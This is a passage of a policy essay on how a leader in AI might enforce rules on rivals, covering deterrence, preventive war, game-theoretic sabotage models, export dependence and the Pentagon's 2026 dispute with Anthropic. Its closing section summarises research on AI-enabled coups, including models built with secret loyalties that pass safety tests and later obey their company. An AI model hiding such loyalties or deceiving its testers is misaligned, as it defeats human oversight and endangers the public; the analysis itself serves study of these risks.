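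IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about how visible AI projects would be to rivals. It expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that the United States could keep technical developments secret. But it notes that doubts about whether today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence are more common among influential people in China than in the United States, so China might see the evidence and misread it. Although satellites can show that a data centre has doubled in size, they cannot show that the software inside has started to improve itself, which might happen without any new construction.

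Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. His doubt is reasonable because even a fairly accurate intelligence service raises many false alarms when the event it watches for is rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the leader is about to make a decisive breakthrough, and that the rival's intelligence service raises an alarm 90% of the time when this is true and 10% of the time when it is not. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

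Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a saboteur only needs to stop the leading project, which may run at a few sites. That is true at first, but an owner who keeps backup copies of a model's weights can restore it on other chips. Damage to one data centre would therefore often delay the project by weeks or months, which is too short to make the attack in the example worthwhile.

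The most serious difficulty with MAIM is setting the threshold for an attack. If AI improves through a thousand small steps, as Mazarr expects, no particular step justifies an attack, and each side may set the threshold differently. A leader that expects sabotage also has a reason to hurry and hide, because a capable enough AI system could block the attack. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither had to strike early. Under MAIM, both would have to be ready to strike first, and he and his co-authors fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

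Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make the standoff more stable. Governments could tell one another which acts would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities, and accept inspections that separate ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. They could also agree on shared off-switches. These measures would supply much of what is missing, but they require considerable cooperation between rivals, whereas the paper presents MAIM as a source of stability that needs no long treaty negotiations. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not expect the standoff to last for decades. MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might try than as a dependable way to stop a leader.

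### Would anyone start a war over AI?

People who want to race for superintelligence often assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a rival with the same assumptions has a reason to attack the country that is racing. Anyone who argues for a race on these grounds must therefore also accept a high risk of great-power war.

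Specialists disagree widely about how high the risk of a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest put it at the low end of the estimates, and Hendrycks and colleagues put it at the high end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that might lead a state to attack, either to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival.

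A preventive war may be unlikely because a government has to take a decisive advantage seriously before it will risk a war to stop a rival gaining one, and Rendall and colleagues think most policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The record of attacks on nuclear programmes fits this. The United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but did not, even though China had no bomb before 1964. It did bomb Iran's in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

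These grounds for doubt could weaken quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be especially likely to accept that risk again if a rival's AI were plainly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. They also worry that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. A war there could cut off the leader's supply of chips even if nobody had planned a preventive attack.

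Policymakers need to understand what powerful AI may bring, but warning them could make war more likely, because the odds of an attack depend on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI draws this dilemma from RAND's findings. Public talk of winning for ever could also make war more likely. In the example, it would lower the share the rival expects and so make the rival willing to accept greater losses in a war.

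### Sabotage as a game

Game theory also helps explain why both sides might choose sabotage even though both lose by it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two players, starting with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Root finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its policy alone.

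He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. The two sides might cooperate to limit the spread of AI only when he includes growing dangers to everybody, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

The payoffs in the next table are invented to show how such changes could work. Each number is what one side gets.

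| What the two sides do | Single round | With a wonder weapon | Single round with shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this side sabotages | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Only the other side sabotages | 0 | −10 | −3 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | 1 | −2 |

In the single round, a side that sabotages gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side also sabotages. Both sides therefore sabotage and get 1 each.

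Repeating the game usually makes cooperation easier, because a player that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. If each side responds to sabotage by never cooperating again, cooperation can last as long as the next round counts for at least (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1), or a third, as much as the present one. With a wonder weapon, the minimum rises to (10 − 3) ÷ (10 − 1), or 78%. A decisive lead in AI could also end the game, so that no punishment would follow. If there were only an even chance of another round, the next round could count for at most 50%, which is below the 78% needed, and cooperation would collapse.

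The last column assumes that sabotage by either side makes both hurry and skip safety tests, which adds a 10% chance of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 30. Sabotage is then worse than holding back if the other side holds back (1 instead of 3), but still better if the other side sabotages (−2 instead of −3). Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are now both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects of the other. Assurance can therefore change the outcome in a game like this, which it cannot do in the single round.

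The results depend on payoffs that nobody can measure. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, disputes the Prisoner's Dilemma label on these grounds. It distinguishes racing to build nuclear weapons, which can be a Prisoner's Dilemma, from using them, which benefits neither side when both can retaliate. An earlier RAND report modelled a different choice, whether to speed up AGI development, which depended on how governments weighed the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived dangers. Such models are most useful for identifying which beliefs would have to change for governments to behave differently.

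### Coalitions and middle powers

Rivals that cannot stop a leader alone can combine against it, which political scientists call balancing. Suppose the leader has 45% of the world's computing power for AI, its main rival has 15%, and ten other countries have 4% each. If all ten side with the rival, their coalition has 55%. If four of them join the leader instead, the leader's side has 61%. Middle powers could therefore decide whether a lead became overwhelming, at least where computing power can be pooled.

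Some countries have more influence than their share of computing power suggests. An American leader that lost access to Taiwan's chip factories, Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips would soon have trouble expanding its data centres. That influence would fade if the leader's AI learned to design and run replacement factories, so these countries could ask for the most while the lead still looked modest.

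But Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for protection from their neighbours. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states form alliances against whoever threatens them most, which need not be the strongest power. If he is right, many American allies would stay with an American leader and bargain for a share of the benefits, much as in Amodei's entente plan. China would more easily attract countries that fear the United States, and it can offer them open models they can run without American permission.

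Coalitions are also slow. European states formed the first one against revolutionary France in 1792, but only the sixth took Paris, in 1814. Each member had reason to let others do the fighting, and France made separate deals with several of them. Rivals would have much less time to recover from such failures if a leader pulled away in two years than if its advantage grew over a generation.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

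Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not engage in "trampling", or using a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. The United States has its own reasons to reassure them, since a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won. A promise from AI companies would not be enough, because foreign governments may treat a company's abilities as the state's. Chinese military researchers did so after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go.

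Two problems make reassuring rivals harder than in ordinary diplomacy. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might look trivial once AI had made the country much richer and more powerful. Its intentions may also change, because power may change its leaders and because even an honest government cannot guarantee what the government in office ten years later will do.

Governments usually make their promises believable by accepting a loss when they make them or risking one if they break them, but most such measures work badly here. Paying a large sum up front to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive government would pay it too. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a war until it is strong. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise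 to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world would need other states' trust less.

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. In one version, the United States would place many of its AI chips in a country it did not control. American users could run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The difficulty is that the deposit would have to be worth more than the leader would gain by breaking the agreement. In the earlier example, that gain is 40 units a year for 19 years, or 760 in all, which is over fifteen years of the leader's present income.

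The leader's most reliable promise would be one it could not break. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that would fire only in response to an attack, or would switch themselves off on entering a rival's airspace. They also imagine a mechanism that would cut the power to military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Each side would have a strong motive to fool the sensors, and the rival would still have to check that the United States was not building weapons without these limits elsewhere.

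The United States could take more modest steps now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. That requirement would need careful wording. One bill defined a significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, which might not cover an AI-enabled attack that involved no soldiers and was over in a day. Some steps could also backfire, since rivals could infer from a new rule about AI-derived weapons that such weapons may be coming.

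None of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American superiority and American hostility. But a rival is unlikely to be certain of either, and a modest change in its beliefs might be enough to prevent war. Suppose the rival in the example thinks a decisive lead is 70% likely. Waiting is then worth 468 units to it, less than the 600 it expects from war. If the leader convinces it that there is a 30% chance of restraint even with a decisive lead, the likelihood of facing an unrestrained leader falls from 70% to 49%. Waiting is then worth about 628 units, so the rival holds off.

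Mazarr would begin with formal American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI programmes, backed by better intelligence, continued investment, and AI infrastructure that could survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. A country that could withstand an attack would have less reason to panic. But if the leader's data centres could survive sabotage, its rivals would lose a way of stopping it. Resilience therefore protects an aggressive leader as well as a peaceful one, unless the rivals become resilient enough to withstand whatever the leader builds.

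### Could AI make promises binding?

Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments. One use would be inspection. Governments dislike foreign inspectors because they may learn secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending an AI system instead. It could examine the code and commands at a data centre and report only whether the site was creating a forbidden model. Both sides would first have to trust the system, and its reports would not cover sites that the leader had kept hidden.

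A more ambitious idea is to build AI systems that refuse to help with an attack even if their own government orders it. If the leader's power came mostly from its AI, such a refusal would restrain it more than any signed agreement. Patell and Guest explain that this is not yet possible, because developers cannot make models refuse reliably and anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove its refusals. A model that would never design a weapon might still make a scientific discovery that people could turn into one. The model and each of its successors would also have to refuse to help build any system without the same restriction. Engineers who managed this would give up some of their ability to correct the system if its goals turned out to be wrong.

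AI might also reduce the danger by giving governments better information. In her paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable. Better information would help if it showed that nobody was close to a decisive lead, but if somebody was close, it would remove the doubt that had been holding rivals back.

### What governments did in 2026

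So far neither superpower has acted as though a decisive moment were near. Early in the year Mazarr observed that American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there, and that most Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which the use and spread of AI mattered as much as having the best model. In October, Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence. Several nations have also promised that humans will keep control of nuclear launch decisions, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep this promise.

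After a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if an AI system accidentally broke into foreign computers and the victim took it for sabotage. Talks could also help the two sides agree on which projects they would find threatening. But Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, because an aggressive government can offer them as easily as a peaceful one. The dialogue would begin to address the commitment problem only if it led to inspections or limits that each side could check.

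### What reassurance would cost the leader

A leader that wanted to impose its rules could not reassure its rivals without giving up some of those rules. With a war cost of 400, the rival in the example will wait only if it expects at least 29 units a year after the shift, which leaves the leader 71. The leader could get 90 only by making a promise the rival believes and then breaking it. If war would cost the rival 800, as a nuclear war easily might, the rival would settle for 10 units a year. How much the leader must concede therefore depends on how much its rivals fear war compared with submission.

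Patell and Guest define restraint narrowly, as not threatening a rival's existence. That would rule out overthrowing its government or taking away its means of survival, and in practice probably taking away its nuclear weapons too. A restrained leader could still set rules on trade, shipping or technical standards, and so might shape much of the international order. But Patell and Guest warn that once the United States could make binding promises, adversaries could press it for more, including some it ought to refuse.

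The kind of assurance a leader gave would also affect which rules it could impose. A leader that had only made a public promise could still enforce any rule it liked, while one that had disabled its means of attack could enforce only what trade, money and its remaining forces allowed. A deposit with a time limit would fall in between. Patell and Guest suggest that the two sides could use the interval to negotiate the shape of the international order, or that the rival could use it to catch up. Ikenberry's victors accept limits on their power after they have won, but an AI leader might have to accept them beforehand, while its rivals can still harm it, and those rivals would then help write the rules.

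## How power over rivals becomes rules they follow

Suppose a leader is far ahead in AI, nobody has stopped it, and it wants other countries to follow its rules. For each rule, it has to decide who must comply, detect violations, and make sure violators end up worse off. It can do this in three main ways: command, dependence and consent. Under command, it imposes the rule and punishes violations by force. Under dependence, it supplies AI models, chips and cloud services (computing rented over the internet) only to those who follow the rule. Under consent, other governments agree to the rule in return for shared benefits and guarantees.

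The routes are easiest to compare using a single rule, such as a ban on training any AI model with more than 10^27 calculations. That limit is a hundred times the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The leader might want the ban to keep rivals from catching up, or because it fears that somebody will build a superintelligence and lose control of it.

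### What the ban would cover

The size of a training run is a product of four numbers:

calculations = chips × calculations per chip per second × share of capacity used × seconds

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, reaching the limit takes about 29 million chip-days, which a developer could split into different combinations of chips and days.

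| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^27 calculations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 years |
| 81,000 (Huawei's Horinger data centre) | 12 months |
| 290,000 | 100 days |
| 1.16 million (SpaceX's Colossus 2) | 25 days |

At first, inspectors could ignore an isolated site with 10,000 chips. But if algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, after four years a training run one eighty-first the size would produce an equally capable model. The small site could then finish such a run in 36 days without breaking the ban. To stay effective, the limit would have to fall every year, and it would gradually apply to universities and ordinary companies, so the power to lower the limit would matter as much as the original limit.

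### Command

A leader using command could exempt itself from the limit and forbid everyone else to exceed it. Its inspectors would count the chips leaving each factory and visit data centres to check what was running there. If they found a forbidden run, the leader would seize the chips or destroy the site. This arrangement resembles the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, except that the leader would not need its rivals' votes.

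Frequent visits would catch most forbidden runs at known sites. Inspectors who arrive without warning about once a year have a 24% chance of visiting during a 100-day run, and coming about once a month raises that chance to 96%. Hidden sites are a harder problem because inspectors have to show that none exist.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its long-range missiles and any nuclear weapons programme, and kept trade sanctions on it while inspectors checked. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, and they left in 1998. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. The imposed rule had largely worked, but the countries enforcing it could not tell, and some of them went to war over stockpiles that did not exist.

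A rival gains by breaking the ban if

gain from a secret run > chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a secret run is worth 100 units to the rival, and an attack on its data centres would cause a loss of 200. The ban deters the rival if the chance of being caught is above 50%. If the rival thinks the leader would attack only half the time after finding a breach, the expected loss from being caught falls to 100, and even certain detection would barely deter it. Fearon's doubts about coercing nuclear-armed states apply to this threat too, so command could enforce this ban on most countries long before it could enforce it on China, Russia or the United States.

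### Dependence

Under dependence, only customers have to comply. The leader sells chips or rents out computing power on condition that nobody uses them for a run above the limit. A cloud provider can see roughly how large a customer's job is, because the job runs on the provider's own machines. Chips that a customer has bought are harder to monitor, though they could be designed to report their location or not to work in very large clusters. The leader can punish violations without using force, by cutting off further supplies.

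The penalty is only as large as the value of the access a country would lose. If access is worth 125 units to a country and a secret run is worth 100, the leader has to catch at least 80% of breaches to deter it. If the country then develops its own chips and access is worth only 60, no rate of detection will deter it. Cutting off a country also gives it a stronger reason to find another supplier.

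In 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to attach stricter conditions to their sales. India kept the reactor, tested more bombs in 1998, and won an exemption from the group's main condition in 2008. The rules still slowed nuclear programs in many other countries, which had less money and fewer engineers to manage without the suppliers.

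The Biden administration issued an export regulation in January 2025 that is the closest the United States has come to the example rule. It would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, though some could have qualified for more. Performing 10^27 calculations with 50,000 chips would take about 19 months. The Trump administration withdrew the regulation in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, objecting that it reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. A leader that rations its exports offends the countries it wants to make dependent on it, and a new government can drop the policy at once.

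### Consent

A ban by consent would apply to the governments that joined, normally including the leader. Members would declare their large data centres and let one another's inspectors in. In return for staying below the limit, they might get cheap use of the leader's models, a share of the income from AI, and a guarantee that nobody would use AI to attack them. A member that cheated would lose these benefits, and the others could resume training.

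Mutual inspection can also reduce the motive for cheating, because governments partly want a secret run in case someone else is already doing one. Suppose a secret run is worth 100 units to a government, and 60 of those come from that fear. If the government trusts the inspections, the gain falls to 40. If getting caught means losing membership benefits worth 80, a 50% chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating. If members stop trusting the inspections, the gain returns to 100. That is more than the 80 they would lose, so even certain detection would not deter them, and the agreement could collapse even if no one had broken it.

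The leader may struggle to get its rivals to accept an equal ban, because such a ban helps whoever is ahead when it starts. A leader that has already trained a model above the limit keeps it, while the others promise never to build one. Its rivals would probably ask it to share that model, put it under joint control or give them something of comparable value. States have agreed to unequal rules before, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty let both of the strongest rivals keep their nuclear weapons.

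| | Command | Dependence | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep to the limit | Everyone except the leader | Countries and firms that need its supplies | Members, normally including the leader |
| How others notice a breach | Imposed inspections, spying | Cloud records, reports from chips | Declarations, mutual inspections |
| What the offender loses | Chips, data centres, perhaps its government | Models, chips and cloud services | Shared benefits and others' restraint |
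| Where it is weakest | Nuclear-armed states, hidden sites | Countries with another supplier | Terms that strong rivals will not accept |

A leader would probably combine these methods. It could use its chips to persuade most countries to sign, and threaten only the few that refused. But adding one method can weaken another. For example, a government that joined under threat has little reason to report its neighbour's hidden data centre.

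### American technology on American terms

American policy already relies heavily on other countries' dependence on American technology. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes selling the full "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Groups of companies would put together export packages, and government bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help close deals that meet American security requirements. An executive order from the same month, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), adds that American standards and governance models should be "adopted worldwide".

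The plan also covers monitoring and punishment. Officials are to watch for new smuggling routes and explore using location checks on advanced chips to make sure that none end up in "countries of concern". Allies could face tariffs if they sell an adversary anything that American companies are barred from selling it. The United States could also subject these allies to the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The administration prefers agreements among selected countries over relying only on treaty bodies.

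These conditions concern security and resale, and the plan doesn't limit how large a model a customer may train. The United States cannot ask for much because, as the administration says, countries will turn to its rivals if it fails to meet demand. It therefore has to offer customers a better deal than those rivals would.

In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, China had about 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%, according to Adam Segal's essay *The AI Balance of Power* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Segal thinks middle powers might never catch up if building models continues to require enormous energy and capital and AI begins to improve itself. They would then have to choose the United States or China as their supplier, although they might still play the two off against each other.

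### China's alternative

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). It will be based in Shanghai, and its stated purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair through international cooperation.

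China presents WAICO as an organization that countries join by consent. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). But a column in The Jakarta Post points out that WAICO "binds no one". On the three tests for a rule, WAICO has members, but they have no obligations yet, so they can't breach any. It might still give China a place to draft rules that WAICO's members adopt later, much as existing standards bodies do for others.

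Open models give China more immediate influence. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal, for example, further trained a version of the Chinese model Qwen on 20 African languages, according to CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download*. China gains users, goodwill and engineers who know its software, but it gives up much of its power to punish users because it cannot take back a downloaded model.

These downloads make an American threat to cut off supplies less frightening, though they would not help anyone break the ban on large training runs, because such runs require chips. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist Michael McFaul expects developing countries to ignore American warnings about communism if Chinese models are cheaper and Washington offers no alternative.

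Export controls can also strengthen a rival supplier. InfoCom reports that Nvidia told investors its exclusion from China's data centre market had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument because it wants to sell there, but the claim is plausible, since a programmer who has spent two years writing software for Huawei's chips will not switch back quickly.

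### Empires of AI

In October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States and China are already building empires of AI. They define an empire as one that extends authority over distant peoples who have not explicitly agreed to it. They think the two countries can make others dependent without conquering or allying with them, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026).

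Their main historical comparison is with nineteenth-century Britain, whose power, in their account, came less from its vast territory than from the coaling stations, sea routes, telegraph cables and sterling finance that the world economy needed. Today's equivalents are chips, minerals and models, and the centre can grant or cut off access to them. A government may run public services on a foreign model that it cannot inspect, and a company may build a product on a service whose owner can raise the price or withdraw it overnight. Minerals and cheap labour flow to the centre from countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Kenya.

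The comparison explains how a country can influence others without ruling them, but the essay also gives reasons to doubt that either empire could dictate terms, since each can hurt the other. As Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises it, the United States dominates advanced chips, but China has a near-monopoly on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

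In October 2025, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to suspend their newest restrictions for a year, including an American rule that extended export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes a broader pattern in which the United States has been scaling back its threats so that adversaries will not cripple important parts of its economy. A country leading in AI would escape this pressure if its AI could invent substitutes for rare earths, or mine and refine them cheaply, but no country has done so yet.

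Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think how long the empires last may depend on money. American technology companies have committed to invest more than $600 billion in 2026, much of it borrowed, while China reportedly plans to spend $295 billion on data centres over five years. In 2024 the American government paid about $881 billion in interest on its debt, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. They see this as a warning sign of imperial decline, because a state that keeps borrowing must eventually choose between its technological lead, its commitments abroad and its welfare spending.

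The economist Andrew Watt objects that a government is not crushed by debts in a currency it issues. He would ask whether the country has enough real resources, such as power stations and skilled workers. His objection weakens the comparison with Britain in 1945, which owed a great deal abroad, but a government must still choose how to use those resources. A data centre and a naval base may need the same electricians. If AI brought the growth that Davidson imagines, the choice would become much easier.

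The essay's history of empires also makes the routes harder to tell apart. Ferguson and his co-authors observe that the longest-lasting empires worked informally with local elites, while those that relied heavily on violence tended to be short-lived. An AI leader might likewise enrich a few ministers and business owners in another country, who would then enforce its rules there until their own citizens removed them.

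### Do standards amount to control?

A power with a large market can set technical standards without leading in the technology. The European Union has no leading smartphone maker, but in 2022 it passed a law requiring a common charging port, and Apple gave the iPhone that port the next year.

Most technical standards are partly self-enforcing. A company that sells a phone with an incompatible radio loses customers, because the phone cannot make calls. The same applies to file formats and protocols for messages between AI agents. But a government may gain a great deal by breaking rules on territory, weapons or the size of training runs while everyone else complies. Such rules need punishment from outside, so success with technical standards is weak evidence of being able to enforce them.

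Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that countries can have great power over a rival and still fail to change its behavior. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the main network for international payments and blocked exports of advanced chips. Few countries have ever had so much control over the systems another relied on. The sanctions hurt Russia badly, but it kept fighting because its government valued the territory more than access to those systems.

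Some AI standards do concern politics. The American plan says Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it calls for tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. In China, models must pass ideological as well as security reviews. If hundreds of millions of people got their news and legal advice from one country's models, that country could influence what they thought was normal or fair, and perhaps which international rules their governments supported. This influence would be slow and hard to direct, and a government could resist it by retraining an open model.

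Even the vocabulary of AI is hard to impose on a rival. In September Trump told the United Nations that AI should now be called "Super Intelligence". According to The Jakarta Post, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the change but gave no sign that it planned to use the term.

Control of standards therefore gives a leader part of the order as defined at the start, mainly in trade and technology. It helps with the training ban only if the leader can build the limit into chips that everyone needs. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an earlier essay in Foreign Affairs, goes further and denies that either country can achieve true dominance in technology. That claim is safer for the present than for a future with an intelligence explosion.

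### If the leader is a company

A company could be the leading actor if it had the best AI and decided for itself how to use it. Unlike a state, it would have no territory of its own, so its offices and data centres would always be under some government's law. It also could not sign treaties or vote in the UN, and it would have no lawful force beyond security guards.

Because of these gaps, a company could not use most of the routes. To enforce the training ban by command, it would have to send inspectors into foreign data centres, and only a government's army could get them in. It could sign contracts with other companies that promised to respect the limit, but it could not offer anyone protection from attack. The route that suits it best is other companies' dependence on its services. A cloud company, for example, could refuse to rent its machines for any training run above 10^27 calculations,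 and apply that rule in every country where it does business.

Segal thinks technology companies could set safety standards that restrict what governments can do, and could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over tax or content. Their influence comes partly from money. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times what the US government put into non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies also understand their systems better than any regulator does, so a government may enact rules that a company drafted. This is the easiest way for a company to shape the international order, because the state supplies the territory, the treaties and the force.

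Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt liken companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to the English and Dutch East India companies, which issued coins, levied taxes, kept armies and negotiated with kings as equals. In May 2025, AI and chip companies struck deals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that exchanged technology for money and cheap energy, and the three writers regard these deals as effectively imperial concessions. But they also say that today's companies cannot move chips or build data centres without a government's permission.

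What later happened to the English company supports that caveat. It ruled much of India with an army larger than Britain's own, but under a charter that Parliament could change. Parliament tightened its control in 1773 and 1784, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 the British government took over the company's territories and forces. Even a company with territory and an army, which AI developers lack, lost its power to the state that had chartered it.

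### The Pentagon dispute and the White House accord

A contract dispute tested the relationship in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful military purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving most of them six months to switch, as Tsiphorah Fried recounts for the Hudson Institute. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American company.

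Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complaining that the military had become "dependent on this one provider", which wanted a say in military operations. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the government would have been entitled to stop doing business with the provider for this reason, since an army cannot let a private company keep an off-switch for technology the army relies on. But he objects to the government trying to ruin a company that would not sell on the government's terms.

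The penalty's severity depends on how far it reached. Reason describes it as forcing Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut their business ties with Anthropic, which could have been disastrous. Patel describes a milder penalty that would require contractors to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, and he thinks Anthropic could survive that. Anthropic sued, and in May the two sides were still in court and negotiating privately.

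Each side had limited power over the other. Anthropic could refuse, but it could not stop the government from buying a competitor's model or threatening Anthropic's other business. The government could expel a supplier with one order but needed months to replace it. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran when the Pentagon issued the designation. Patel expects the balance to shift toward AI companies. If AI becomes part of every product, a contractor forced to choose between its AI supplier and a small amount of Pentagon business may drop the Pentagon.

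Seven months later the government sought an agreement with the companies. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign, according to The Jakarta Post.

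The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty. Auditors could help detect breaches if they are free to look. The Jakarta Post mentions that an Anthropic breach in January involving its AI agents went unnoticed until August. The accord also applies to companies, not countries, and gives the United States no new way to make China or anyone else comply.

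The government chose to make the terms voluntary, and a later government could reverse that choice. The same government controls chip exports, chooses its suppliers and had shown in February how roughly it could treat one of them, so the voluntary terms do not prove that the companies are in charge. In China, Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party commands the technology companies, even where their interests differ.

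### How a company might displace its government

Taking over the state would be the way around all this. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. The report begins with the fact that a coup needs many people to go along with it, a protection most countries take for granted. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, for instance, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters may no longer need anyone's cooperation.

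The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into their models, so that military robots pass every safety test and later obey the company. Or a few insiders could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, and use it to gain power step by step. Only the first requires the plotters to already hold public office.

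A company would find it hard today to stage a coup using AI systems secretly loyal to it. Those loyalties would have to survive years of testing and updates, and the government would first have to give the systems control of real weapons. The plotters would also depend on a few engineers, any of whom could reveal the plan, although they would need fewer if AI did the engineering. Other AI companies could help the government resist. Each of these obstacles shrinks as AI takes over more of the work.

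A company that succeeded in a coup would gain its country's territory, army and treaty rights, and would then face the rest of the world as any other leading state does. Allies might desert it, cutting off its access to their chip factories and machine makers. A coup could therefore change who writes the leading state's rules, and how much restraint others expect from it, without making those rules easier to enforce abroad.

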